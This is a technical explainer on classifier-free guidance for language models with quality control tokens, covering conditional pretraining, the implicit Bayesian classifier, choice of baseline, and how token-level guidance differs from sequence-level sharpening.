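# Classifier-free guidance on control tokens and the implicit quality classifier

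## Control tokens, conditional training and where guidance came from

Classifier-free guidance is a method of sampling from a generative model that gives a condition, such as the label "malamute" for an image or "good" for a passage of text, more influence than it had in training. Researchers developed it for image generation in 2021 and 2022. In a language model, it compares predictions of the next word with and without the label, then pushes the output further in the direction the label moves the prediction. The labels relevant here are control tokens, which are markers placed before a text in the training data to state some property of it, such as its quality. Control tokens are older than guidance, and the two ideas developed separately for several years.

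### How a language model picks the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, written h, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token v that could come next. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives a probability p(v|h) for every token. During training, an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters so that the token that came next in real text gets a higher probability. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so the model also defines a distribution over entire texts.

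To generate text, a program draws one token from p(v|h), appends it to h and repeats. Most programs adjust the probabilities first. Temperature divides all logits by a number T before the softmax, so a T below 1 concentrates probability on the most likely tokens and a T above 1 spreads it out. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, while nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) explains why these adjustments are useful. When asked for the capital of Australia, a well-trained model gives Canberra the most probability but leaves some for Melbourne and Sydney, so sampling from the unadjusted probabilities sometimes produces the wrong city. Always taking the most likely token avoids this but tends to produce repetitive text.

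Temperature and truncation look only at how probable a token is. They offer no way to ask for a particular kind of text.

### Control tokens

CTRL, a language model with 1.63 billion parameters from Salesforce Research, was an early large-scale attempt to control generation with tokens in the input. Keskar and colleagues trained it on 140 GB of text and put a "control code" in front of each sequence. The code named the source (Wikipedia, Reviews, a particular Reddit forum) and was sometimes followed by finer codes such as a star rating. The model was still trained to predict the next token v from the preceding text h, but because the code c was also in its input, it learned p(v|h,c) instead of p(v|h).

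The codes changed what CTRL wrote. Given "Reviews" and a rating of 5.0, it wrote a happy customer's review of a hair product. With a rating of 1.0, it described a flimsy phone case and "a complete waste of money". Web addresses also served as codes, even made-up ones. Given an invented address about a US president meeting a British prime minister, CTRL wrote about Bush and Blair when the address contained 2007, and Trump and May when it contained 2018. Keskar and colleagues also used the model to guess which source a sentence resembled, by comparing how probable the sentence was under each code. They did not use that guess to guide generation, and because CTRL always had a code in front of the text, it never learned to predict text without one.

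### Conditional training on quality

A code for "Wikipedia" can be assigned from a document's recorded source, but a code for quality requires a person or a program to judge the text. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used automatic scorers to do this and built the results into pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from raw text.

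Conditional training starts by cutting each document into segments (sentences for prose, lines for code). A reward model, meaning any program that returns a number for how desirable a segment is, scores each one. Segments that reach a fixed threshold get a "good" token in front of them, and the rest get a "bad" token. The network then trains on the labelled text with the ordinary next-token objective. It still learns from the bad segments, but always with the "bad" token in front of them. At generation time, the user puts the "good" token first and samples as usual.

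Korbak and colleagues tried this on three tasks. To avoid offensive language, they scored sentences with Detoxify, a classifier of toxic comments. To avoid leaking personal information, they used a detection tool to count names, email addresses, phone numbers and similar details. For code, they counted violations of PEP8, the style guide for Python. In the last two tasks the threshold was zero, so a single detected violation made a segment bad. The models were small even for the time, with 124 million parameters, and were trained on 3.32 billion tokens of text.

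The comparison covered ordinary pretraining and four other ways of using the same scores:

- Filtering throws out documents with a poor average score and repeats the rest to fill the training budget.
- Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of the tokens in bad segments.
- Reward-weighted regression gives better-scored segments more weight in training.
- Advantage-weighted regression does the same after subtracting a learned estimate of the expected score.

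The average toxicity score of generated text fell from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011 with conditional training. Conditional training reduced general ability slightly. After further training on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the conditionally trained toxicity model averaged 71.4, compared with 72.1 for the ordinary model and 58.2 for reward-weighted regression. Conditional training was also the only method that, in all three tasks, no other method beat on both desirable output and closeness to the much larger GPT-3. But filtering produced cleaner Python and did better on a test of working code, and unlikelihood training held up best when an adversary searched for prompts that would provoke toxic replies. Every method kept getting worse through all ten rounds of that search.

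Timing also mattered. On personal information, conditional training from the start reached a score of 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 for the best model that trained normally on the first half of the data and used the data's scores only in the second half. The tools that labelled the training data also graded the output, so some of the gain in all of these figures may come from fitting the tools.

Korbak and colleagues report in their appendix that they left a random 1% of sentences unlabelled. They did this because they measured general ability on text from GPT-3, which contains no control tokens, and a model trained only on labelled text did slightly worse on it. Their models therefore learned something about predicting without a label, though from very little data. The appendix also describes their sampling, in which they conditioned on "good", set the probability of "bad" to zero, and drew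 tokens at a temperature of 0.7 with nucleus sampling. Although their models could predict both with and without the control token, they never contrasted the two predictions, so the paper contains no test of classifier-free guidance.

Researchers still use such labels. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) puts each document's web address before its text, *Safety Pretraining* (2025) scatters a warning token through unsafe passages, and *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) varies when such tags first appear in pretraining. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends the good/bad pair to 844 semantic features, which a 3-billion-parameter model receives through a separate encoder that the text cannot alter.

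### Guidance in image generation

Guidance was developed to address a practical problem with diffusion models. These models make an image by starting from random noise and removing a little at a time, using a network that predicts the noise at each step. By 2021 they captured the variety of real images well, but their individual images looked worse than those of the best competing systems. In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) suspected that this was partly because the competing systems could give up variety for sharper individual images, while diffusion models had no good way to do so.

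Classifier guidance adds a second network, an image classifier trained on noisy images. At every step, the sampler computes which small change to the half-finished image would most raise the classifier's probability for the wanted class, then shifts the image in that direction. A scale factor sets the size of the shift.

A scale of 1 is correct in theory, since it turns a model of all images into a model of images of one class. In practice, the finished pictures did not look like the intended class, and the classifier gave them about a 50% chance of belonging to it. At a scale of 10, that probability rose to nearly 100% and the pictures improved. Guidance above the theoretically correct strength therefore began as a way to fix pictures that did not match their class. Dhariwal and Nichol pointed out that multiplying the classifier's gradient by s is equivalent to raising its probability to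 the power s, which favours the images to which the classifier assigns the highest probability.

Guidance reduced the variety of the generated images. On a model that already took the class label as input, Dhariwal and Nichol measured precision, the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones, and recall, the share of real images that fall within the range of generated ones. Precision rose from 0.69 without guidance to 0.82 at a scale of 1 and 0.88 at a scale of 10, while recall fell from 0.63 to 0.52 and then 0.32.

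Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, raised two objections to classifier guidance. The classifier has to handle noisy images, which rules out off-the-shelf classifiers. Following a classifier's gradient during sampling also resembles an attack on a classifier, which casts doubt on the results because the usual quality scores rely on one. Their alternative removes the extra network. During training, they randomly replaced the class label with an empty one, a step called label dropout, so that a single network learned to predict both with and without the label. At each sampling step, they ran it both ways and combined the results as (1 + w) times the conditional prediction minus w times the unconditional one. Dropping the label 10% or 20% of the time worked about equally well, and 50% was worse.

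The table gives their results for images of 128 by 128 pixels with 256 sampling steps. FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) compares the whole collection of generated images with real ones, so it gets worse when either quality or variety drops. Lower is better. The Inception score is higher, and better, when a classifier can confidently place each image in one class and the images cover all the classes. It doesn't measure variety within a class. The second column converts w to the guidance strength γ = 1 + w.

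| w | γ | FID | Inception score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7.27 | 82.45 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.43 | 158.47 |
| 1 | 2 | 7.86 | 297.98 |
| 4 | 5 | 21.53 | 421.03 |

A little guidance improved both FID and the Inception score. By γ = 2 the entire gain in FID had disappeared, while the Inception score kept rising. (The paper describes FID as "monotonically decreasing" beyond its best point, but the reported values increase, which means FID got worse.) At w = 3 the images also had unnaturally saturated colours. Ho and Salimans got the best FID with weak guidance on both of their data sets, with w = 0.3 here and w = 0.1 for smaller images.

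### The formula for tokens

Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, carried the method over to ordinary language models by applying it to the logits. With h for the text so far, c for the condition and v for a candidate next token, the sampler draws v with probability proportional to

p(v|h) · [p(v|h,c) / p(v|h)]^γ

and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. In logits this is a straight line: take the unconditional logit, and add γ times the difference between the conditional and the unconditional one. At γ = 0 the condition has no effect and the model samples as if no control token were there. At γ = 1 the formula reduces to p(v|h,c), which is ordinary sampling with the control token, as in CTRL and in the experiments of Korbak and colleagues. Above 1 the sampler goes further in the same direction than the training data ever did. The ratio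 in the brackets does the work because, by Bayes' rule, it measures how strongly a token speaks for the label.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that the text so far is "The argument is" and only three words can follow. Without a control token, the model gives "simple" 50%, "elegant" 30% and "stupid" 20%. With the "good" token, it gives them 50%, 45% and 5%. The guided probabilities are about 42%, 57% and 1% at γ = 2, and about 33%, 67% and 0.2% at γ = 3. "Elegant" overtakes "simple", even though "simple" is the most likely word both with and without the token, because "elegant" is the only word whose probability the token raised. Lowering the temperature would instead favour "simple".

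The baseline prediction, in the denominator, need not be unconditional. Sanchez and colleagues also allow a "negative prompt", which describes what to avoid. For a model with quality markers, the natural counterpart is the prediction after the "bad" token. They mostly used prompts rather than control tokens, and they got the unconditional prediction by deleting the prompt, with no special training. That is reasonable for a prompt, since language models see plenty of text that starts without earlier context. It is riskier for a control token that preceded every training passage, because the network never learned what to predict without it. Label dropout fixes this by removing the token from some passages during training.

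Papers define the guidance scale differently. Sanchez and colleagues use γ as defined above, and the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) uses the same scale but calls it s. The textbook reports that a diffusion model called DiT-XL/2 improved from an FID of 9.62 to 2.27 at s = 1.5, which Ho and Salimans would write as w = 0.5. *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026) follows Ho and Salimans in measuring only the excess over ordinary conditional sampling, which it calls λ, so γ = 1 + λ. A "guidance scale of 1.5" can therefore mean a γ of 1.5 or 2.5. Dhariwal and Nichol's scale equals γ when they guide an unconditional model, and γ − 1 when they guide a model that already takes the label.

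Every guided token needs two passes through the network, one with the control token and one with the baseline. Sanchez and colleagues say this almost doubles the computation. The doubling also matters when comparing image results. At 256 steps, Ho and Salimans beat the FID of 2.97 that Dhariwal and Nichol had reached with a classifier, but at 128 steps, which Ho and Salimans regard as the fair comparison for speed, their best FID was 3.02.

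## How two predictions from one model define a classifier

Bayes' rule turns the ratio in the guidance formula, p(v|h,c) / p(v|h), into a statement about the label. If the text so far is h and token v comes next, the probability that the text deserves the label c is

p(c|h,v) = p(v|h,c) · p(c|h) / p(v|h)

Dividing both sides by p(c|h) gives

p(v|h,c) / p(v|h) = p(c|h,v) / p(c|h)

The left side contains only the language model's next-token predictions. The right side is the factor by which the token changes the probability that the label fits the text.

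In the earlier example of "The argument is", the ratio is 1.5 for "elegant", 0.25 for "stupid" and 1 for "simple". Suppose texts that begin this way turn out good 40% of the time. Then "elegant" raises that chance to 60%, "stupid" lowers it to 10%, and "simple" leaves it at 40%. These percentages follow from the two predictions and the starting 40%, without a network trained to output them, which is why Ho and Salimans called the equivalent quantity for images an "implicit classifier".

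Sampling doesn't require the starting 40%, because p(c|h) is the same for every candidate token at a given step and cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. Guidance therefore samples each token in proportion to p(v|h) · p(c|h,v)^γ, the unconditional prediction multiplied by the classifier's probability to the power γ. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) goes through the same algebra for models that generate text by removing noise, starting with a separately trained classifier and ending with a conditional and an unconditional prediction.

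### The running verdict

When the label describes a whole document, p(c|h,v) is the probability that the finished document will fit the label if the model samples the rest unconditionally.

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, used a separate classifier to make this forecast. They cut each labelled training text at every position and trained a small network to predict the finished text's label from each fragment. They then multiplied the language model's token probabilities by the network's output. In one test, the system had to complete a couplet with a ten-syllable line that rhymed with "fear". After seven syllables it wrote "pretty", which doesn't rhyme with "fear" but takes up two syllables and leaves room for "clear" as the tenth. A classifier that scored only the words written so far would not have given "pretty" an advantage.

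Peysakhovich and Berman (2026), in *Reward Weighted Classifier-Free Guidance as Policy Improvement in Autoregressive Models*, describe the forecast in terms of reward. If a good text has a reward of 1 and any other text has a reward of 0, p(c|h,v) is the expected reward after choosing v. They also cover more than two outcomes, where the expected reward is the sum of each outcome's reward times its probability given the text so far times its ratio of conditional to unconditional prediction.

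The ratios also combine over a whole text. Let x be a text with tokens v₁ to vₙ, and let hᵢ be everything before token vᵢ. Then

Σ log [p(vᵢ|hᵢ,c) / p(vᵢ|hᵢ)] = log p(c|x) − log p(c)

Each token's ratio is the probability of the label after that token divided by the probability before it. Multiplying the ratios cancels the intermediate probabilities and leaves the last probability divided by the first. If 40% of all texts are good and the first three tokens have ratios of 1.5, 1.2 and 0.5, the probability that the text is good goes from 40% to 60%, then 72%, then 36%. Stopping at any token gives the probability for the text up to that point.

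*GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) used such a running classification to steer a large language model with a smaller one. The smaller model had one code for the desired kind of text and another for the undesired kind. At each step, *GeDi* multiplied the probabilities of the text's tokens under each code, weighted the two products by how common each kind of text was, and computed the desired code's share of the total. Two predictions, one per code, score the whole vocabulary at once, whereas an ordinary classifier has to process every candidate token separately. Krause and colleagues estimated that their method needs roughly 10,000 times less computation for a vocabulary of over 20,000 tokens.

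In practice they modified Bayes' rule, dividing the log-probabilities by the length of the text and multiplying them by a learned scale, because this worked more reliably on texts of different lengths. Under the exact formula, small differences between the log-probabilities under the two codes add up over a long text until one code's probability is close to 1. Dividing by length prevents that, but the result is no longer the probability that Bayes' rule gives.

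### An example with three continuations

Suppose a text can end in three ways. The table lists each ending's unconditional probability, its chance of being good, and its resulting probability under ordinary conditional sampling (γ = 1) and under guidance at γ = 3.

| | Ending A | Ending B | Ending C | Mean chance of being good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being good | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | |
| Unconditional probability | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.42 |
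| Conditional on "good" (γ = 1) | 0.429 | 0.357 | 0.214 | 0.50 |
| Guided (γ = 3) | 0.128 | 0.296 | 0.576 | 0.70 |

The conditional row gives each ending's share of the good texts. Out of 1,000 texts, 600 have ending A, and 180 of those are good. Another 300 have ending B, of which 150 are good, and 100 have ending C, of which 90 are good. That makes 420 good texts, and 43% of them have ending A. A perfectly trained model therefore gives A a probability of 43% after the "good" token. A is the worst ending, but it is so common that it still supplies more good texts than B or C.

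No label in the training data corresponds to the guided row. The texts labelled "good" contain C 21% of the time, those labelled "bad" contain it less than 2% of the time, and no mixture of the two reaches 58%. To get the guided row by training, a developer would need three independent raters for every text, each with the chances in the table of calling it good, and would keep only the texts that all three approved. Of the original 1,000, about 16 texts with ending A would survive, 38 with B and 73 with C, which are the guided proportions. (A fixed rule such as a style checker can't play the part of the three raters, since it gives the same answer each time.)

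Yang and Klein mention that they could take this extra step and strengthen their classifier by multiplying its output by a constant, but they chose not to because it "deviates from our Bayesian factorization". Krause and colleagues raised their classifier's probability to a power above 1, as a heuristic to push the text harder toward the desired class.

Guidance only redistributes probability among continuations that the model can already write with the control token in front. The guided weight of a token can also be written as p(v|h,c)^γ / p(v|h)^(γ−1), which is zero whenever the conditional prediction is zero. If the training data contained a brilliant fourth ending that the model had failed to learn and gave zero probability, raising γ would not make the model produce it.

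Real models rarely give a token a probability of exactly zero, but a token with a tiny probability under both predictions can still have a high ratio between them. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) therefore excludes tokens that are too improbable under the conditional prediction, even when the implicit classifier scores them highly. The paper acknowledges that this plausibility mask departs from the probabilistic interpretation of guidance.

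### Choosing the baseline

A probability can't exceed 1, so when the baseline is the unconditional prediction, the ratio p(c|h,v) / p(c|h) can't exceed 1 / p(c|h). In the example with three endings, this limit is 1 / 0.42, or about 2.4, and ending C comes close to it with a ratio of 2.1.

The ceiling matters most when nearly all text carries the "good" label. If 95% of texts are good, the ratio can't exceed 1.053, so even at γ = 3 a token can gain at most 17% over its unconditional probability. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 can't increase that gain, because they already sum to at least 1 when γ is 1 or more. Reductions have no such limit. A token that lowers the chance of a good text from 95% to 5% has a ratio of 0.053, and at γ = 3 its weight is about 0.00015 times its unconditional probability. With labels like these, guidance mostly suppresses bad tokens and can do little to favor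 an excellent word over an acceptable one.

Using the "bad" prediction as the baseline removes the ceiling. Applying Bayes' rule to each label and dividing one result by the other gives

p(v|h,good) / p(v|h,bad) = [p(good|h,v) / p(bad|h,v)] / [p(good|h) / p(bad|h)]

The right side compares odds instead of probabilities. A 95% chance is odds of 19 to 1, and odds grow without limit as the chance approaches 100%. The logarithm of the odds ratio is the change in log-odds that the token causes. The table shows both ratios for a text that starts with a 95% chance of being good.

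| Chance of being good after the token | Ratio to unconditional | Ratio to "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| 95% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 99% | 1.04 | 5.2 |
| 99.9% | 1.05 | 53 |

A given γ therefore has a much stronger effect with the "bad" baseline. In their formula for negative prompts, Sanchez and colleagues replace the unconditional prediction with the negative one throughout, so γ = 1 still gives ordinary conditional sampling. With that formula, ending C has a probability of 78% at γ = 2 and 98% at γ = 3, compared with 39% and 58% for the unconditional baseline. A γ tuned for one baseline is thus little help in choosing one for the other.

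The lack of a ceiling also makes the "bad" baseline more sensitive to error. If 5% of the training text is bad, the model learns the denominator from only that 5%. With this baseline, a step from 99% to 99.9% also increases the ratio tenfold, although a labeller who mislabels one text in a hundred could hardly detect the difference. Peysakhovich and Berman point out that ratios are unstable when the denominator is small, because a small absolute change is then a large proportional one. Even with the unconditional baseline, they allowed only tokens from the smallest set that held 95% of the unconditional probability.

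Contrasting two labels doesn't always remove the ceiling. Krause and colleagues compared the desired and undesired labels, but they converted the comparison back into a probability before raising it to a power. That probability cannot exceed 1, so their method has the same ceiling as the unconditional baseline.

### When the identity holds

Bayes' rule is exact for true probabilities, but a network only estimates them. For the ratio to be a real classifier, both predictions must come from one joint distribution of texts and labels. The unlabelled training text must also contain good and bad text in the same proportions as the labelled text, and both predictions must be conditioned on the same prompt, if there is one.

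#### One joint distribution

The softmax makes each prediction sum to 1, but it doesn't make the conditional and unconditional predictions consistent with each other. If 42% of texts are good and the predictions are consistent, the ratios over a finished text can't multiply to more than 2.4. A product of 3 would reveal an inconsistency, because it would mean that the text has a 126% chance of being good. Comparing two codes and normalising, as Krause and colleagues did, always gives a number between 0 and 1, but this hides the inconsistency without removing it.

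Ho and Salimans noted that the difference between the two learned predictions in their image model is not, in general, the gradient of any classifier. They also cited earlier findings that models trained to classify usually do better than classifiers derived from generative models through Bayes' rule. Krause and colleagues responded to the same findings by adding a classification objective to training, which made their model a better classifier but a worse predictor of the next token.

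With true probabilities, multiplying a language model by a classifier gives the same distribution as training the language model on labelled text, but estimates of that distribution can differ widely. In Yang and Klein's test on the closing couplets of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets, the classifier method satisfied the rules of metre, rhyme and sentence ending 44% of the time, compared with 21% for a version of the same language model fine-tuned with labels.

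When the two predictions are inconsistent with each other, the ratio still measures how much the control token changes the model's output, but part of that change is error, which guidance magnifies. At γ = 3, if the conditional probability of a next token is twice what it should be, that token's weight becomes eight times too large. If the unconditional probability is half what it should be, the weight becomes four times too large.

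#### The same mix of labels

Label dropout meets this requirement if the passages that lose their labels are chosen at random. Korbak and colleagues met it by leaving 1% of sentences unlabelled. Żołna, Cabi and colleagues (2024) also met it in *GATS*, where they trained robot agents to follow written instructions and hid the instruction at random 2% of the time.

Suppose instead that a developer leaves out the labels on news articles because the scoring program handles them poorly. The model then learns to treat a missing label as a sign of news. If q(v|h) is its prediction without a label, the ratio becomes

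p(v|h,c) / q(v|h) = [p(c|h,v) / p(c|h)] · [p(v|h) / q(v|h)]

The first bracket is the quality classifier. The second measures how much more typical the token is of the data as a whole than of news. Guidance amplifies both terms equally, so it would steer the text away from news vocabulary even if that vocabulary were no worse.

Krause and colleagues saw a similar effect in a model trained on film reviews. When they sampled from it directly, it tended to turn any prompt into a film review. The word "cinematic" is common in both positive and negative reviews, so comparing the positive code with the negative one cancels out its effect. Comparing the positive code with a general language model would have made "cinematic" look like evidence of a positive opinion.

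The problem is milder if the unlabelled text differs from the labelled text only in its proportion of good to bad documents. Suppose 95% of the labelled documents are good, but only half of the unlabelled ones are. The ratio is still a valid classifier for a collection that is half good, and its ceiling at the start of a text is 2 instead of 1.05. The less good text the unlabelled part contains, the closer the baseline is to the "bad" prediction.

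A model with only two labels can also do without unlabelled training text. Ho and Salimans noted that one can recover the unconditional prediction by averaging the conditional ones, weighted by how common each label is. For a language model the average is

p(v|h) = p(good|h) · p(v|h,good) + p(bad|h) · p(v|h,bad)

The weights here are the probabilities of each label given the text so far, which change with every token, rather than the overall share of good text. Peysakhovich and Berman, who weight many outcomes at once, use the overall frequencies in the training data instead, because estimating each outcome's probability from the text so far would require generating many completions. With a two-valued label, this substitution only changes the strength of guidance, but with many outcomes it can also change which tokens guidance favours.

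#### The same prompt on both sides

When both predictions include the prompt u, the ratio is p(c|u,h,v) / p(c|u,h), which measures quality given the prompt. If the baseline omits both the prompt and the control token c, the ratio becomes p(u,c|h,v) / p(u,c|h), which measures how strongly the token v suggests both the control token and the prompt. A word that repeats the question would then get a high ratio even if it didn't improve the answer.

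Sanchez and colleagues used both arrangements. When they deleted the prompt "The dragon flew over Paris, France" from the baseline, guidance raised the probability of words about dragons and cathedrals and lowered that of "Queensland" and "1913", so it was measuring relevance to the prompt. In their chatbot experiments, they kept the user's question on both sides and changed only the style instruction, for example from "write an appropriate response" to "write a sad response". The second arrangement is the right one for a quality token. *Cola2* (2026), which generates text partly through a compressed representation, includes this requirement in its derivation by keeping the shared context fixed and dropping only one extra condition from the baseline.

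### Labels on sentences instead of documents

Korbak and colleagues report that labels on single sentences or lines worked substantially better than labels on whole documents. With sentence labels, the implicit classifier's p(c|h,v) is the probability that the current sentence will turn out good, given the earlier sentences and their labels. The log-ratios add up to a score for that sentence alone, and the sum restarts at the next control token.

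A sentence-level classifier probably gives a stronger signal per token than a document-level one. If 42% of texts are good, the log-ratios over an entire good text can't add up to more than 0.87, however long the text is. That averages less than 0.001 per token over a 1,000-token document, but can reach 0.04 over a 20-token sentence. The drawback is that a sentence-level classifier predicts only how the current sentence will turn out, while a document-level classifier also accounts for what is likely to come after it. For example, "Then he told them exactly what he thought of them" is harmless in itself, so a sentence-level classifier wouldn't penalize it even if an insult is almost certain to follow.

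When labels apply to individual sentences, a single "good" token at the start of the text covers only the first sentence. Once that sentence is complete, a rule-based scorer's score for it is fixed, so in theory the ratio between the two predictions is 1 for later tokens and guidance has no effect. To guide the whole text, the sampler has to insert "good" before every sentence in the conditional prediction. The baseline should keep the earlier control tokens and omit or replace only the current one. Korbak and colleagues left a random 1% of sentences unlabelled, which gave their models examples of an unlabelled sentence among labelled ones.

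They didn't design their sampling for this. For toxicity and personal information, they blocked both "good" and "bad" after the opening token, so later sentences had no label. Python was the only task where they let the model generate "good" before each new line.

The control tokens had to be blocked because the training objective included them, so the models learned to predict the next label as well as the next word. The label predictions at the start of each sentence directly estimate p(c|h). If the model gives "good" a probability of 0.95 and "bad" 0.05, then conditioning on "good" cannot make any word in the coming sentence more than 1.053 times as likely as it is under the unconditional baseline.

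## Which distribution guided sampling draws from

When the model makes only one choice, as in the example with three endings, guidance weights each option by its unconditional probability times its chance of being good raised to the power γ. For texts longer than one token, the output is generally not a sample from p(x) · p(c|x)^γ, the distribution usually used to motivate guidance, even when both predictions are perfect. The sampler rescales the probabilities at every token, which changes how likely one finished text is compared with another.

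### The sequence-level sharpened distribution

The distribution that guidance is supposed to produce weights each complete text x and normalises once:

π(x) = p(x) · p(c|x)^γ / K

Here K is the sum of p(x) · p(c|x)^γ over all texts. At γ = 0 the distribution is that of the unconditional model, and at γ = 1 it is the distribution of texts that carry the label. Raising γ further moves probability toward the texts most likely to carry the label.

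The same distribution is the best compromise between a high p(c|x) and staying close to the unconditional model. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log [q(x) / p(x)]

which is zero when q and p are identical and grows when q favours texts that are rare under p. Among all distributions q, the one that maximises

E_q[log p(c|x)] − (1/γ) · KL(q‖p)

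is π, where E_q is the average over texts drawn from q. Substituting the definition of π turns the expression into (1/γ) · [log K − KL(q‖π)]. K doesn't depend on q, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum is at q = π. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation*, use this form for any reward, such as the predicted stability of a protein. Setting their reward to log p(c|x) and their penalty on divergence to 1/γ gives the expression above.

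1/γ is the weight on the penalty for departing from the unconditional model. In the example with three endings, raising γ from 1 to 3 increases the average of log p(c|x) from −0.79 to −0.42 and the KL divergence from 0.08 to 0.81. Because the objective uses the logarithm of p(c|x), replacing a text that has a 1% chance of being good with one that has a 2% chance counts as much as replacing one that has a 50% chance with one that is certain to be good.

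At the sequence level, more guidance can't reduce the expected log p(c|x), because its rate of change as γ increases is the variance of log p(c|x) under π, which is never negative. More guidance also can't reduce the average of p(c|x), the share of texts that turn out good. The rate of change of that average is the covariance between p(c|x) and its logarithm, which can't be negative either because the logarithm increases with p(c|x).

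### What normalising at every token changes

Token-level guidance, the method that programs actually run, divides by a separate normaliser at each step:

Z(h) = Σ_v p(v|h) · [p(v|h,c) / p(v|h)]^γ

This sum measures how far apart the two predictions are. The Rényi divergence of order γ of a distribution P from a distribution Q is

D_γ(P‖Q) = [1/(γ−1)] · log Σ_v P(v)^γ · Q(v)^(1−γ)

Like the KL divergence, which it approaches as γ goes to 1, it is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. With the conditional prediction as P and the unconditional one as Q, the sum inside the logarithm is the normaliser, so

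Z(h) = exp[(γ−1) · D_γ]

*What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (He, Rojas and Tao, 2025) gives the same formula for models that fill in masked tokens.

The probability of a whole text under token-level guidance is the product of its guided token probabilities. The ratios in that product multiply to p(c|x) / p(c), as the previous section showed, which leaves

p(x) · [p(c|x) / p(c)]^γ / [Z(h₁) · Z(h₂) · … · Z(hₙ)]

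The numerator is the sequence-level weight, up to a constant. The denominator varies between texts because each text has its own sequence of partial texts h₁ to hₙ. When γ > 1, a text loses probability, compared with the sequence-level distribution, at every partial text where the conditional and unconditional predictions disagree. The next token matters most for quality at these partial texts. If the divergences had the same total for every text, the denominators would cancel and the two distributions would be equal.

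### When more guidance lowers quality

Suppose a perfect model starts a text with S or R, each with probability 0.5. Every text that starts with S is good with probability 0.6, say because 60% of raters like it. If the text starts with R, the next token determines whether it is certainly good or certainly bad, and the two outcomes are equally likely.

| γ | Token-level: share starting with S | Token-level: mean quality | Sequence-level: share starting with S | Sequence-level: mean quality |
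|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 0.78 | 55% | 0.78 |
| 3 | 63% | 0.75 | 30% | 0.88 |
| 5 | 71% | 0.71 | 13% | 0.95 |
| 20 | 97% | 0.61 | under 0.01% | nearly 1 |

Mean quality is the average chance that a generated text is good. It is 0.55 for unguided sampling and 0.78 for ordinary conditional sampling. Stronger token-level guidance makes the texts worse, even though both predictions are exact. The sequence-level distribution instead moves toward R, whose ending is certain to be good.

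The cause is that the sampler relies on a forecast that is correct only if the model writes the rest of the text without guidance. At the first token, the implicit classifier gives S a 60% chance of leading to a good text and R a 50% chance. But the sampler also applies guidance at the second token, where it never picks the bad ending, so R would lead to a good text every time. Raising γ makes the sampler rely more heavily on this inaccurate forecast.

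After S, the conditional and unconditional predictions agree, so the normaliser Z is 1. After R, the conditional prediction gives the good ending a probability of 100% and the unconditional prediction gives it 50%, so Z = 2^(γ−1). Token-level guidance therefore divides the weight of text that starts with R by 16 at γ = 5 and by 524,288 at γ = 20.

To sample from the sequence-level distribution one token at a time, a program would have to weight each candidate by p(v|h) times the average of p(c|x)^γ over all unguided completions. Token-level guidance instead raises the average of p(c|x) to the power γ. At γ = 5, both calculations give 0.6⁵, or 0.08, for S, because all its texts have the same quality. For R, the average of the powers is 0.5, while the power of the average is 0.03. Uehara and colleagues build the average of the powers into their "soft value function". This average is hard to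 compute because it depends on how quality varies among the possible completions, and the implicit classifier gives only their mean quality.

With a perfect model, token-level guidance still never does worse than unguided sampling. At each step it shifts probability toward tokens with a better forecast under unguided sampling, and guiding the later steps does at least as well as that forecast. *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2025) proves a result of this kind for agents that choose actions. There is no such guarantee relative to γ = 1, the alternative that matters to someone who already has a control token.

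Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys (2026), in *Commitment Before Realization*, derive when slightly more guidance helps. Their models generate text by filling in masked positions, and they define the chance of success from a state by assuming that all remaining steps use ordinary conditional sampling. When γ is raised slightly above 1 at one step, the gain is proportional to the covariance, across the possible next states, between the log-ratio of the conditional to the unconditional prediction and the chance of success from that state. In the example above, the log-ratio is higher for S than for R, but at γ = 1 the chance of success is 0.6 after S and 1 after R. The covariance is about −0.018, which closely matches the fall in mean quality between γ = 1 and γ = 2.

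Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys also tested a real model, LLaDA-Instruct, on 13 kinds of writing task with checkable constraints, using 200 prompts for each and γ = 3. In every task, guidance increased success on some prompts and reduced it on others. Some of the reduction may come from errors in the model's predictions, so the experiment doesn't isolate the forecasting problem.

### Hard labels

A label is hard when the text fully determines it. The quality labels of Korbak and colleagues are hard because a program assigned them by a fixed rule. For a hard label, p(c|x) is either 0 or 1, and raising either value to a positive power does not change it. The sequence-level distribution is therefore the same for every γ above 0 and contains only good texts. A perfect model would already produce this distribution at γ = 1.

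Token-level guidance still changes the output. Suppose a fixed rule, rather than a panel of raters, judges the texts in the S and R example, so that 60% of the texts starting with S pass and 40% fail. A perfect model then writes only good texts at every γ ≥ 1, but the share starting with S rises from 55% at γ = 1 to 97% at γ = 20, as in the table. Guidance reduces variety by steering the sampler away from openings from which an unguided model would often fail, and it doesn't improve quality.

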